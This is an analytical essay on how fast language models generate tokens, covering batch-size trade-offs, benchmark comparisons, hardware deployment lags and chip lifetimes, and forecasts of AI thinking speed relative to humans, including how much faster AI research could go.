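An operator who fills the memory gets almost seven times the throughput from Rubin as from the H100, and customers receive tokens 1.6 times as fast. If the operator keeps the batch small instead, throughput and token speed are both 5.7 times those of the H100. On Rubin, the small batch therefore delivers tokens to each customer 3.6 times as fast as the full-memory batch, with only 17 percent less throughput.

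That is much better value than any fast mode on sale, mainly because this model's caches are large. When Rubin's memory is full, they take up 15 times as much space as the weights, so nearly all the reading is of caches, which requests in a batch can't share. Leading models have far more weights and often compress their caches, which makes small batches more expensive for them. Messages between chips would also slow both operators. With 186 requests, each all-reduce carries about 3 MB, and going by Wang and colleagues' timings on B300s, 160 all-reduces could add around 2 ms to Rubin's 4.2 ms.

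### MLPerf and InferenceX

Published benchmarks mostly report throughput at a required minimum speed. MLPerf, the industry's standard benchmark, has an interactive test with Llama 2 70B that allows at most 40 ms per token, which means at least 25 tokens per second. A system that could run much faster scores higher only by serving more requests at that speed.

In the April 2025 results, NVIDIA reported that eight B200s had three times the throughput of eight H200s on this test. But the B200s used 4-bit numbers, while the H200s used 8-bit ones. The B200 reads memory 1.67 times as fast, and the shorter numbers halve the bytes per weight, so together they would allow a gain of up to about 3.3 times. A fixed model keeps its number format, so only the hardware's share of the gain would count, and that was probably the smaller share.

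In the same round, a rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs had up to 30 times the throughput of a server with eight H200s on Llama 3.1 405B. The rack has nine times as many GPUs, so each one produced up to a little over three times as much, again with fewer bits per number, and none of the 30-fold gain was in serial speed.

Software improved quickly too. NVIDIA reported that H100s ran Llama 2 70B with 1.5 times the throughput they had a year earlier. Anyone comparing an old chip's launch results with a new chip's current ones would mistake that software gain for a hardware gain.

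SemiAnalysis' InferenceX benchmark is better suited to the question because it regularly reruns open models and plots throughput per chip against serial speed. In October 2025, NVIDIA used its results to report that a B200 running Llama 3.3 70B at 50 tokens per second per user produced over 10,000 tokens per second, four times as many as an H200. A reader can also use these curves to find how much faster a B200 could serve each user at the H200's throughput.

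The best comparison of serial speed alone, with a single request, is still the small model of Spector and colleagues, which ran 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast on the B200 as on the H100. Larger models would probably gain more.

### How a model's speed changes after launch

A deployed model can speed up without new chips. DeepSeek's new drafter, described earlier, made V4 57 to 85 percent faster for each user at the same throughput. At 23 percent a year, cheaper hardware would take two to three years to match that gain. On July 30, 2026, OpenAI raised Fast mode for GPT-5.6 Sol, a model it was already selling, to as much as 2.5 times the standard speed, but didn't explain how.

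The speed available to users of a fixed model can also fall. Anthropic offers fast mode only on its recent models. It removed fast mode from Opus 4.7 on July 24, 2026, and scheduled its removal from Opus 4.8 for November 30. Customers who stayed with Opus 4.7 could no longer run it at up to 2.5 times the standard speed, although neither the model nor the chips had become slower.

A model's speed varies from hour to hour because, under heavy demand, batches grow and speculative decoding helps less. OpenAI advertises Fast mode partly for its steadier speed at peak demand, which suggests that the standard service slows down then. If a customer's traffic grows too quickly, OpenAI may serve some Fast mode requests at standard speed and charge the standard price for them. Anthropic's coding tool likewise drops back to standard speed when a customer reaches the fast-mode limit.

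OpenAI's guarantees to large customers are accordingly modest. For GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, it promises that the median speed in Fast mode, measured over five-minute periods, will exceed 50 tokens per second 99 percent of the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol it promises more than 80, the same as for GPT-4o, despite several years of faster chips. It promises more than 100 on some cheaper models, such as GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.4 mini. Because these are different models, we can't use these figures to tell how hardware affects the speed of any one of them.

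## The delay before new hardware reaches a deployed model

A deployed model benefits from faster chips only when its operator moves it onto them. New chips take months or years to reach data centers in quantity, and operators then keep them for years, so most models run on hardware slower than the best on sale.

### Why a smooth trend arrives in steps

A chip's performance per dollar hardly changes while it is on sale. Epoch AI scores this relative to an H100 at its 2025 price. The H100's score rose from 0.80 in early 2023 to 1.00 at the end of 2025, or about 8 percent a year. The GB200, a Blackwell chip, scored 1.72 when sales began in late 2024 and 1.76 a year later. Most of the growth in performance per dollar comes from buyers switching to newer chips. The table shows how quickly they switched, based on Epoch AI's estimates of shares of AI chip spending.

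| Quarter | H100 and H200 | Blackwell (GB200 and GB300) |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 Q3 | 71% | 0% |
| 2024 Q4 | 51% | 20% |
| 2025 Q1 | 21% | 47% |
| 2025 Q2 | 14% | 60% |
| 2025 Q3 | 7% | 72% |
| 2025 Q4 | 1% | 79% |

Because of this switch, average price-performance was nearly flat until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled, rather than rising steadily at the fitted trend of 49 percent a year. An operator who bought H100s in early 2023 and again in mid-2024 got only 11 percent more performance per dollar the second time. An operator whose second purchase was GB200s in early 2025 got more than twice as much per dollar as in 2023.

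Smaller steps occur when a company changes its mix of chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom shipped about 65 percent more of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but the total computing power of the chips shipped doubled, so the average chip was about 20 percent more powerful.

### From first shipments to running chips

NVIDIA has released a new hardware generation about every two years since 2020, with improved versions in between. Production then takes time to build up. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3*, NVIDIA began making Rubin parts in volume in the spring of 2026 and shipped the first full racks in August.

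Rubin brought in nearly $20 billion by late October, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026), and NVIDIA called this the fastest ramp in its history. It was a record in dollars but not clearly as a share of sales, since Rubin made up about 19 percent of NVIDIA's data-center revenue that quarter and the GB200 had taken about 20 percent of all AI chip spending in its first quarter. If Rubin follows Blackwell's path, it will account for most new spending by the spring of 2027.

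Shortages could lengthen the delay. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90 percent of the world's HBM and of its advanced packaging, the process that joins memory and processor, but only about 12 percent of the most advanced processor dies. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* describes HBM, the part that matters most for decoding, as perhaps the tightest constraint in late 2025. NVIDIA's commitments to suppliers rose from $119 billion to $390 billion in half a year, and the latest increase was mainly for memory. Even so, the research firm DIGITIMES found that worldwide server shipments fell 0.8 percent in the third quarter of 2026 because of shortages of processors, memory and other parts, and that Rubin had supply problems too (UDN's *研調：2026年第3季全球伺服器出貨季減0.8% 第4季Arm架構新機放量* (2026)).

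How long an operator waits depends on what it still lacks. Epoch AI gives these rough lead times:

| What the operator needs | Lead time (years) |
|---|---|
| Rented GPUs | about 0 |
| Its own GPUs | about 0.5 |
| A new data center | 1–2 |
| A very large data center or power plant | 2–3 |
| More capacity at an existing chip factory | about 2 |
| A new leading-edge chip factory | 4–5 |

Epoch AI now estimates that a data center drawing a gigawatt typically takes 2.1 years to build. When it launched its data-center database, it reported a range of 1 to 3.6 years for the sites it had tracked. When it has no better evidence, Epoch AI allows 150 days between a completed roof and first operation for fitting out the interior, installing racks and connecting the network.

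These two years don't have to delay every upgrade, because companies can start building before the chips exist and put new chips in old buildings. Microsoft now expects its data centers to last 25 years instead of 15 (ServerNews, *Microsoft увеличила срок службы ЦОД до 25 лет*), which is long enough for a dozen chip generations at the current pace. But new chips may need more power and cooling than an old building can supply (Rajgopal, 2026, *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*). Late buildings also cause delays. Microsoft invested $45.2 billion in one recent quarter instead of the expected $50.7 billion because some partners didn't have data-center capacity ready in time.

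Once the racks arrive at a finished site, the wait is short. Large cloud companies had Rubin systems in production in about a month, half the time the previous generation took. Microsoft cut the time between delivery and live use in its largest regions by about 20 percent in one quarter.

Operators must also tune the model's kernels for the new chip. For long conversations, SemiAnalysis says they also need good software to route each conversation to the machine holding its KV cache, move caches between machines, and offload some caches to cheaper memory. Operators seldom disclose how long this work takes. The one-month figure suggests that a first working version comes quickly, but full speed takes longer, since H100s were still gaining throughput from better software years after their release. Coding agents that write a megakernel for a few hundred dollars may shorten this stage.

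An operator that is near the front of the queue and has a building ready might therefore run new chips within a few months of their release. One that has to wait for a building or scarce memory could take two years. A year is a reasonable middle estimate.

### A simple model of the delay

Suppose that the best available hardware improves at a steady rate r, so that it grows in proportion to e^(rt). An operator installs chips L years after their release and replaces them every T years. The chips are L years behind on the day they start work and L + T years behind just before their replacement. On average they are L + T/2 years behind, so the operator has about

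e^(−r(L + T/2))

of the best available performance.

If memory bandwidth doubles every four years, r is 0.173. With L = 1 and T = 2, the chips start at 84 percent of the best available bandwidth and drop to 59 percent before the next upgrade. The formula gives an average of 71 percent, so a model whose speed is proportional to bandwidth runs, on average, at 71 percent of the speed it could reach on the latest hardware.

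The loss is larger if bandwidth grows 30 percent a year. It is smaller for a model split across many chips, because in Erdil's formula such a model's speed grows only as the cube root of bandwidth. The last column below assumes that messages between chips don't get any faster.

| Lag L (years) | Upgrade interval T (years) | Bandwidth doubles every 4 years | Bandwidth grows 30% a year | Speed of a split model, bandwidth growing 30% a year |
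|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 77% | 67% | 88% |
| 1 | 2 | 71% | 59% | 84% |
| 1 | 5 | 55% | 40% | 74% |

A constant lag lowers performance at any given time but does not change the long-run growth rate. An operator who is always two years behind gets the same 30 percent annual growth in performance as everyone else, two years later. Forecasters can therefore ignore a constant lag when estimating growth, but not when estimating speed in a particular year.

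The growth rate does change if the lag changes. If the lag L lengthened from one year to two over a decade, the growth rate r would fall by a tenth during that time, from 30 percent a year to 27 percent. Epoch AI's best guess is that each tenfold increase in a company's computing power adds about a year to lead times. But that estimate is for growth in a company's total stock of chips, and an operator can move one model to newer chips without enlarging the stock. Recent evidence from Rubin and Microsoft suggests that installation, at least, is getting faster.

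### Why old chips stay in service

An operator doesn't have to remove old chips when better ones arrive. Once it has paid for a chip, it makes sense to keep using it as long as

running cost per hour / tokens per hour < market price per token.

The purchase price doesn't appear, because the operator can't get that money back by switching the chip off.

According to Zeoli's *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (2026), an A100, released in 2020, costs about $0.40 an hour to run, mostly for data center space, and rents for $1.02 to $1.58 an hour. Rents have fallen about 18 percent a year from $4.10 at launch. If they keep falling at that rate, they will reach the running cost in another five to seven years.

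A faster chip can make an old one not worth running by lowering the price of tokens. Rubin reads its memory 9.4 times as fast as an A100. If it also produces 9.4 times as many tokens, an A100 remains worth running until the price of an hour on Rubin falls below 9.4 × $0.40, or about $3.80. In a shortage, token prices stay high and old chips stay in use longer. The price of one-year H100 contracts fell to $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and had risen to $2.35 by March 2026. Mark Zuckerberg said in October 2026 that even an H100 was worth more than it had been a year earlier, and that Meta would probably keep using its GPUs for a while after writing off their cost (Feeley (2026), in *Millions Watched Zuckerberg Sip A Guinness. Nobody Heard What He Said Next*).

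An operator with no spare power may remove an A100 that is still profitable, because newer hardware can earn more from the same electricity. A B200 does about three times as much computation per watt as an A100.

Physical wear has mattered little so far. Zeoli cites records from a research cluster where operators replaced 0.36 percent of A100s and 0.82 percent of H100s per year. Cloud companies withdrew NVIDIA's K80, V100 and P100 after about seven, eight and nine years, although the chips still worked. These service lives probably overstate how long a chip stays useful for leading language models, because clouds also rent old chips to customers with much lighter work.

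Companies therefore run several generations of chips at once. NVIDIA (2025) reported that its Hopper chips still brought in about $2 billion in their 13th quarter, and that three generations of its chips were fully used. Developers move training to new hardware sooner than they move serving. Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between a chip's release and the last frontier model trained on it. Companies can then use the same chips to serve models, so a model may well run on older hardware than its developer is using to train the next one.

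### The dispute over accounting lives

Companies spread the cost of a chip over its expected useful life, but the figures they choose may not be a good guide to T. SiliconANGLE gives six years for the servers of the three largest cloud companies. Amazon raised its estimate from five years to six in 2024, then returned to five for some of its equipment in 2025, citing the faster pace of technology (Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes*). In the same month as Amazon's cut, Meta raised its estimate to 5.5 years, which it expected to reduce that year's depreciation by about $2.9 billion (Meta, 2025).

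The investor Michael Burry argues that the chips' true useful life is two to three years. He estimates that large technology companies will understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. NVIDIA replied that its customers depreciate chips over four to six years because that is how long the chips have lasted in practice (National Law Review's *The Useful Lives of GPUs* (2025)). Fortune (2026) reports a similar criticism from Brightman, who counts a chip as obsolete once its revenue no longer covers its purchase cost, running costs and cost of capital.

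Much of this dispute is about whether the chips were a good investment, which has little to do with when they leave service. A chip can fail Brightman's test and still earn several times its running cost, so its owner will keep running it even if buying it was a mistake. Rajgopal makes the converse point that the accounting could be wrong even if old chips still work. For serial speed, the evidence on actual use is more relevant, and it suggests that chips stay in service longer than Burry's two to three years. An operator can still move a particular model to new chips sooner and use the old ones for other work.

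### How many upgrades one model sees

Most commercial models don't last long enough to benefit from many generations of hardware. OpenAI switched off the original GPT-3 models in January 2024, about three and a half years after first offering access to them. More recent models have been retired sooner. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Opus in January 2026, after 22 months, and the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2025, after 16 months. GPT-4.5 lasted less than five months in OpenAI's programming interface. There are exceptions, such as GPT-4o, which dates from May 2024 and which OpenAI's speed guarantees still cover.

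If a model is in service for S years and its operator upgrades its hardware every T years, the model gets S/T upgrades on average. With T = 2, that is 1.8 for GPT-3, 0.9 for Claude 3 Opus and 0.7 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These numbers may be too high, because when new chips are scarce, an operator has more reason to use them for its newest model than for one it plans to retire within a year.

A typical commercial model gets one hardware upgrade or none. Memory that gets 30 percent faster each year is 1.7 times as fast after two years. A model limited by memory reads would speed up by the same factor. A model split across many chips would run only about 1.2 times as fast if messages between chips took as long as before. Better software can achieve comparable gains on the old chips.

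Longer trends matter for models with public weights, because anyone can keep running them. A company that downloaded Llama 2 70B in 2023 could have run it on H100s then and could move it to Rubin now. For a developer's private models, a ten-year trend in the speed of a fixed model mostly describes how fast the model would have become if the developer had kept running it.

### Whether to wait for faster chips

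If hardware keeps improving, someone with a very long computation might finish sooner by starting later. In *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* (1999), Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues worked out when this is true for a researcher who can afford one computer, assuming that the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months.

Let N be the time the job would take on today's computer and D the doubling time. A researcher who waits for a time s and then buys a computer finishes after

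s + N · 2^(−s/D).

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best waiting time,

s = t ln(N/t), where t = D/ln 2 ≈ 1.44D.

If computer speed doubles every 18 months, a researcher finishes sooner by waiting for a faster computer only if the job would take more than 26 months on current hardware. For example, a job that would take 41.2 months today takes about 26 months on a computer bought a year later, so the researcher finishes about three months earlier by waiting. *Simulations* (2012) repeats the calculation but warns that Moore's law is only an extrapolation and will fail at some point.

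The threshold is higher for serial speed, which grows more slowly. If serial speed doubles every 2.6 years, waiting for faster hardware gives an earlier finish only for requests that would take more than 3.8 years on current hardware. At 50 tokens per second, a request that long would generate six billion tokens. If serial speed takes eight years to double, the threshold is 11.5 years.

When hardware speed improves in steps, a short wait can be worthwhile even for jobs far below the threshold for a smooth trend. For example, if chips 2.4 times as fast will arrive in two months, an operator who waits for them would finish a four-month job in 3.7 months, including the wait.

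But an operator running a language model can finish sooner by starting now and moving the job when the new chips arrive. Half the work is done after two months, and the other half takes 0.8 months on the new chips, for a total of 2.8 months. The researcher in Gottbrath and colleagues' paper can't do this because the whole budget went to the first computer. An operator who rents chips, or has other uses for the old ones, doesn't have that problem.

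Moving the job is also easy, because the new chips need only the weights and the text so far. They can rebuild the KV cache by processing the text as a prompt, and the model then continues from the next token. For a model with 8 billion weights and a text of 100,000 tokens, rebuilding the cache takes a few seconds at an H100's peak rate.

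## Forecasts of AI thinking speed

Forecasters usually give AI speed as a multiple of human speed, such as 50 times as fast as a person. This figure combines an estimate of the AI's serial speed with an assumption about how fast people think. It does not determine how much sooner the AI would finish a piece of work.

### The speed explosion

The best-known early argument sets no upper limit on speed at all. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, quotes a version that Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 1996. Suppose computing speed doubles every two years because engineers keep designing better chips. Once AIs as capable as those engineers take over the design work and run on the chips they design, each doubling halves the time needed for the next one. The first doubling takes two years, the second takes one, and the total is

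2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years.

Infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. Chalmers calls this a speed explosion and distinguishes it from an intelligence explosion, in which each generation of machines designs a more intelligent one. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012), a reply to Chalmers, makes the same distinction. Chalmers accepts that physics would eventually stop the doublings, but thinks the limit is probably far above human speed.

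The argument assumes that the AI designers' thinking speed rises in proportion to computing power. This was a natural assumption in 1996, when each new processor still ran serial programs much faster, but it is wrong for a language model on today's highly parallel chips. If new chips only did more arithmetic in parallel, the designers would not think any faster, and every doubling would still take two years.

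A smaller but positive effect would only postpone the explosion. If each doubling of hardware performance made the designers 26 percent faster (an exponent of one third), the series would add up to 9.7 years instead of four. A fixed manufacturing delay is a more serious obstacle. If manufacturers need at least six months to turn a design into working chips, however fast the designers think, hardware performance can't double more than twice a year, so the series has no finite sum.

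Chalmers credits the argument to Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, but Solomonoff's equations describe something else. Let c be the size of the research community, with the human one counted as 1, x the computing power that a dollar buys, and R the rate of spending on artificial researchers. Then

dc/dt = Rx and d(ln x)/dt = Ac.

In Solomonoff's equations, spending adds artificial researchers, and a larger research community makes computing power per dollar grow faster. He set the growth rate so that computing power per dollar doubles every four years when the community is the size of the human one. If spending at first adds the equivalent of a tenth of the human community per year, the community becomes infinitely large after about 11 years. He took this as a sign that the equations break down near that point, but still expected at least hundredfold growth.

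This model does not require machines to have a higher serial speed than their predecessors. Chalmers mentions in a footnote that Solomonoff also discussed a "population explosion", which is what the equations describe. They do assume that research divides perfectly among any number of workers. In an afterthought, Solomonoff argued that even this was too cautious, because the parts of one large machine could share ideas far more fully than separate scientists can, so its output would grow faster than its size.

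A modest version of the speed loop already exists in software, where a model can help to speed itself up. *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast* (Harris, 2026) quotes Philippe Tillet, who leads OpenAI's work on running models, as saying that Astra can write high-performance kernels for NVIDIA's chips. But hardware soon limits the gains. The AI-written megakernels described earlier already used 80 percent or more of an H100's memory bandwidth, so on that chip even perfect kernels could make the model at most 25 percent faster.

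### Processor clocks and neurons

Another common argument is that an AI should think at least ten million times as fast as a person, because a GPU's clock ticks about a billion times a second while neurons typically fire between 1 and 100 times a second.

*Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, an essay from 2024, replies that nothing useful happens in one tick. On an A100, reading from the nearest cache takes about 30 ticks and reading from the next one takes 200 to 350. With other delays, even the smallest matrix multiplication takes about 4.5 µs, and one large enough to keep the arithmetic units busy takes about 100 µs. A typical large model might have 100 layers with at least two multiplications each that must run in order, so a forward pass takes

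200 × 100 µs = 20 ms,

or 50 tokens per second.

The essay is right about clocks, but the 20 ms applies when an operator wants to keep the chips busy. At the essay's figure of 4.5 µs per multiplication, the same 200 multiplications would take 0.9 ms, which allows about 1,100 tokens per second. Much of the increase in speed since 2024 has come from operators accepting lower utilization or using chips with shorter delays.

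The essay also concludes that models don't think faster than people in any meaningful sense. By a common estimate, the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations per second, about as many as an H100. A forward pass takes between 10¹¹ and 10¹² operations, so a computer with the brain's capacity could in principle produce 1,000 to 10,000 tokens per second. However, this compares throughput, not how long a person or a model would take to finish a given chain of reasoning.

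One reader of the essay defended the million-fold figure by proposing a chip with a separate multiplier for every weight, just as the brain has a separate synapse for every connection. The reader estimated that an H100 has about 564,000 multipliers, so a model with 175 billion weights would need about 310,000 times as many. Such a machine might run one to two million times as fast as the brain. The essay's author objected that signals take time to cross so much silicon. A chip with 10¹⁵ multipliers would cover about two square kilometers, and light could cross it only about 300,000 times a second. The layers would also still have to run in order. The reader suggested spreading the multipliers over thousands of dies with optical links, but agreed that using the same silicon for slower, shared hardware would be more profitable.

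Taalas's HC1 chip, which has a dedicated circuit for every weight of an 8-billion-weight model, provides some evidence. It takes 59 µs per token, or 59,000 ticks of a 1 GHz clock. A faster design may well be possible, since Taalas also wanted the chip to be cheap, but dedicated circuits clearly don't bring the time per token anywhere near one tick.

### How fast people think

To express tokens per second as a multiple of human speed, we need an estimate of human speed. Jacob Steinhardt collected several in 2023. People speak at about 160 words a minute, read at about 300 and can follow speech at about 400. A 2016 study he relied on for thinking speed found that people think in flashes of words rather than full sentences. The flashes come at about 380 words a minute, but would amount to about 4,200 if written out as sentences. Steinhardt chose 380 because most of the other figures are near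 it. At four tokens for every three words, that is about 500 tokens a minute, or 8.3 per second.

Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, equates 50 times human speed with 500 words per second. This implies a human speed of 10 words per second, which is 600 words per minute or 13.3 tokens per second. By Steinhardt's baseline, 500 words per second is about 80 times human speed.

The choice between 380 and 4,200 words a minute as the speed of human thought matters much more. GPT-6 Astra's standard service produces about 47 tokens per second, which is 5.6 times human speed if people think at 380 words a minute, but only half of human speed if they think at 4,200. Neither baseline accounts for how much each word accomplishes. Language models are wordy, so each word of their reasoning may accomplish less than a word of human thought. But much of their output is code or argument with references, which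 people write far more slowly than 380 words a minute.

### Steinhardt's forecast for 2030

In April 2023, Steinhardt measured GPT-4's speed by having it count upwards. It produced about 370 words a minute, almost exactly his baseline for human speed, while the smaller GPT-3.5 produced about 1,200. His median forecast for large language models in 2030 was 5 times human speed, and he put a 50 percent probability on a speed between 0.5 and 20 times human speed.

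He chose 5 largely because he thought further speed would benefit users little in practice, and did not really extrapolate from hardware trends. He expected larger models to slow AI down and better chips and software to speed it up, but after many hours with the data he couldn't tell which effect would be larger.

His second figure, 125 times human speed, relies on the hardware argument. He argued that an operator could make the model 5² = 25 times as fast by cutting throughput by a factor of 5. This uses the k² trade between throughput and speed, which stops holding once delays between chips take up most of the time. He estimated that the organization that trained the model could run 1.8 million copies at the ordinary speed, each doing a year of human work in 2.4 months. Alternatively, it could use the faster copies to do a fifth as much work in three days.

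### The AI 2027 compute forecast

Dean's forecast supports AI 2027, a scenario from April 2025 in which AIs take over AI research during 2027. Dean expects that by the end of 2027, a leading company will use 6 percent of its computing power to run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI at 50 times human speed.

The calculation starts from memory bandwidth rather than arithmetic. Dean assumes a model equivalent to a dense one with 10 trillion weights, which takes up 5 TB at 4 bits per weight. It runs on a custom chip with the area of 60 H100s, which reads 720 TB/s, about 37 times as much as Rubin. A thousand of these chips could run the model in very different ways:

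- Each chip runs its own copy of the weights for 440 requests. It reads 16 TB per forward pass, so each of the 440,000 requests gets 45 tokens per second.
- Ten chips share each copy of the weights and serve only 10 requests. They read 5.3 TB per pass at a combined 7,200 TB/s, so each of the 1,000 requests gets about 1,350 tokens per second.

The second arrangement leaves out the time for messages between chips, an omission Dean thought unlikely to change the results much. The assumed model has 250 layers. With two all-reduces per layer, each taking 2.4 µs (the best time measured for tiny messages on 64 GPUs), messages would add 1.2 ms to a token time of 0.74 ms. The speed would fall from 1,350 tokens per second to about 515. At 230 tokens per second, the speed Dean expects in early 2027, the same delay would reduce the speed by only about a fifth. Dean's judgment seems reasonable for the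 middle of the range but not for the fast end.

The forecast also contains two different results for the end of 2027. One is a million copies at 500 words per second, or about 670 million tokens per second in total. The other, from Dean's detailed table for the last quarter, is 600,000 copies at 430 tokens per second, or about 260 million in total. The table's figures already account for the smaller model assumed for that quarter, which has 2 trillion weights.

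Some of Dean's hardware forecasts have turned out too low. He expected a larger version of Rubin to reach 19.2 TB/s of memory bandwidth in 2027, but the ordinary Rubin reached it in 2026. He also projected that Cerebras would have a wafer with 34,000 TB/s and 72 GB of memory in 2027. The company's 2026 wafer reaches 43,000 TB/s but still has only 44 GB.

### The forecasts and the speeds of late 2026

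The table puts the forecasts and the speeds of current services on the same scales.

| Service or forecast | Tokens/s | Multiple of 380 words/min | Multiple of 600 words/min |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt's median for 2030 | 42 | 5 | 3.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra, standard | 47 | 5.6 | 3.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra, Fast mode | 84 | 10 | 6.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra, Ultrafast (up to) | 300 | 36 | 23 |
| Dean's table, end of 2027 | 430 | 52 | 32 |
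| Dean's headline figure, end of 2027 | 667 | 80 | 50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast (up to) | 750 | 90 | 56 |
| Steinhardt's faster setting for 2030 | 1,040 | 125 | 78 |

A leading model's standard service is already faster than Steinhardt's median forecast for 2030. We can't attribute this to hardware, because GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra are different models.

GPT-5.6 Sol has also passed the speed in Dean's headline more than a year early, but a service that gives some customers 750 tokens per second is far from a million copies at that speed. OpenAI first offered the service only to selected customers, and Diario TI's *OpenAI prueba Ultrafast para ejecutar GPT 5.6 Sol* (2026) notes that the company didn't disclose what share of requests reaches the maximum.

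Er compares GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast with speeds measured by Artificial Analysis and finds it 11 times as fast as Claude Fable 5 and 5 times as fast as Claude Opus 4.8 in fast mode. These ratios imply about 68 tokens per second for Fable 5 and 150 for Opus 4.8, or 8 and 18 times Steinhardt's human baseline.

### A five-year projection for one model

Holding the model fixed lets us estimate how much speed hardware alone might add. One example is Llama 3 70B with 16-bit weights, running on Rubin GPUs at the end of 2026. With a hop latency of 1 µs, Erdil's formula for the minimum token time gives a best group size of eight chips. Sending messages between chips then takes 1.17 ms per token and reading the weights takes 0.91 ms, so the model produces about 480 tokens per second.

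The table projects this speed to the end of 2031. In the first case, speed grows as fast as price-performance, at 49 percent a year, which is Epoch AI's estimate of the recent rate. In the second, it grows as fast as memory bandwidth, at 30 percent a year. The last two rows apply Erdil's formula to the same bandwidth growth, first with hop latency improving as fast as Patterson's rule allows and then with no improvement.

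| Case | Growth over five years | Tokens/s in 2031 | Multiple of 380 words/min |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point, 2026 | – | 480 | 58 |
| Speed follows price-performance | 7.3 times | 3,520 | 420 |
| Speed follows bandwidth | 3.7 times | 1,780 | 210 |
| Communication-limited, latency improves | 2.6 times | 1,250 | 150 |
| Communication-limited, latency constant | 1.9 times | 890 | 110 |

After five years, the highest and lowest projections differ by a factor of four. An operator who installs new chips a year late reaches each figure a year later. Speculative decoding would raise every figure, but it wouldn't change the growth if operators used it equally well in both years.

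The price-performance case can't apply to this system, because eight chips is already the best number for speed. Cheaper chips would let the operator buy more of them, but a larger group would slow the model down. The case is more plausible for a slow, cheap service whose operator spends the savings on smaller batches, and only until the service reaches the top speed of its hardware. At the more cautious rate of 30 to 40 percent a year, the case implies that speed grows by a factor of 3.7 to 5.4 over five years.

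The bandwidth case describes a model on a single chip, with software that keeps the memory busy. For a model split across chips, the last two rows are more realistic and correspond to growth of 13 to 21 percent a year. Even the lower rate is faster than the cube-root rule predicts, since the rule would give a factor of only 1.55. As memory gets faster, the best group size falls from eight chips to three or four, and these smaller groups spend less of their time sending messages between chips than the rule assumes.

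A different method of sending messages between chips changes both the starting speed and its growth. With one-shot exchanges of 2.4 µs among 64 Rubins, the same model would start at about 2,000 tokens per second. Five years of faster memory would raise this only to about 2,400, because exchanges already take over three quarters of the time.

### From token speed to task speed

An AI that produces tokens 50 times as fast as a person will usually finish its work less than 50 times as fast. As Diario TI notes, an application also spends time reading its input, calling tools and communicating with outside systems. By Amdahl's law, if a share s of a task's time goes to anything other than producing tokens, then producing tokens k times as fast speeds up the whole task by a factor of 1/(s + (1 − s)/k).

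Suppose a coding agent needs an hour for a task. It spends 40 minutes producing tokens, 12 running tests and other tools, and 8 waiting for a person to answer a question. With a model 8 times as fast, the 40 minutes shrink to 5 and the task takes 25 minutes, so the agent is 2.4 times as fast. A model 50 times as fast would save only about 4 more minutes, and even an instant model would leave the 20 minutes spent on tools and waiting.

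| Share of time not spent on tokens | Tokens 8 times as fast | Tokens 50 times as fast | Instant tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.9 | 14.5 | 20 |
| 33% | 2.4 | 2.9 | 3 |
| 80% | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

The share isn't fixed, because an agent can work on something else while a test runs, or write a test that finishes sooner. Human schedules can also make a speedup worth more than the formula suggests. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol runs up to 14× faster with Ultrafast mode* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that research teams that might normally run experiments overnight could instead complete several rounds in one working day. If a job ends after everyone has gone home, nobody sees the result until morning, so a moderate speedup that finishes it before they leave can save many hours. OpenAI also uses the fast service to diagnose failures in its systems, but its engineers still decide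 what to deploy, and they work no faster than before.

### Faster copies or more copies

The same chips can run many slow copies of a model or a few fast ones. Which is better for research depends on how well the work can be divided among copies. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) gives the example of doubling a factory's productivity. No number of engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they have to find, build and test improvements, usually several times over. AI research also has steps that must happen in order. More chips let a company run more experiments at once, but only advances such as faster chips can shorten a single experiment. Copies of one model also tend to have the same ideas, though Trammell expects developers to make them more diverse.

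Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five researchers from leading AI companies about the combined effect of speed and numbers. They imagined that 30 AI copies replaced each employee and that each copy thought 30 times as fast, for 900 times as much thinking in total. Their estimates of how much faster AI progress would be ranged from 2 to 20 times. Most named the running time of experiments as the main bottleneck. If the extra copies added nothing, Amdahl's law implies that faster thinking couldn't shorten 48 percent of research time under the lowest estimate and 2 percent under the highest. A sample of five people from the interviewers' own networks is too limited to narrow this range, but the result shows how much depends on experiments.

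*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* describes a company with the same total computing power as a normal one, but with one week for its research instead of a year, a fifth of the staff and no outstanding researchers. It argues that if this company would achieve far less than a normal one, then a company with 50 times as much thinking time and 50 times as many researchers, all excellent, should achieve far more. Its best guess is that progress would be 20 times faster. One critic replied that progress may depend on the number of experiments near the largest scale, which faster thinking doesn't increase.

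The essay's 50-fold speed advantage includes a factor of 3 because AIs work around the clock, and an unspecified factor for better coordination. Reaching it therefore requires a raw thinking speed of at most about 17 times human speed, or 140 tokens per second by Steinhardt's baseline. Leading models already exceed that in their fastest modes.

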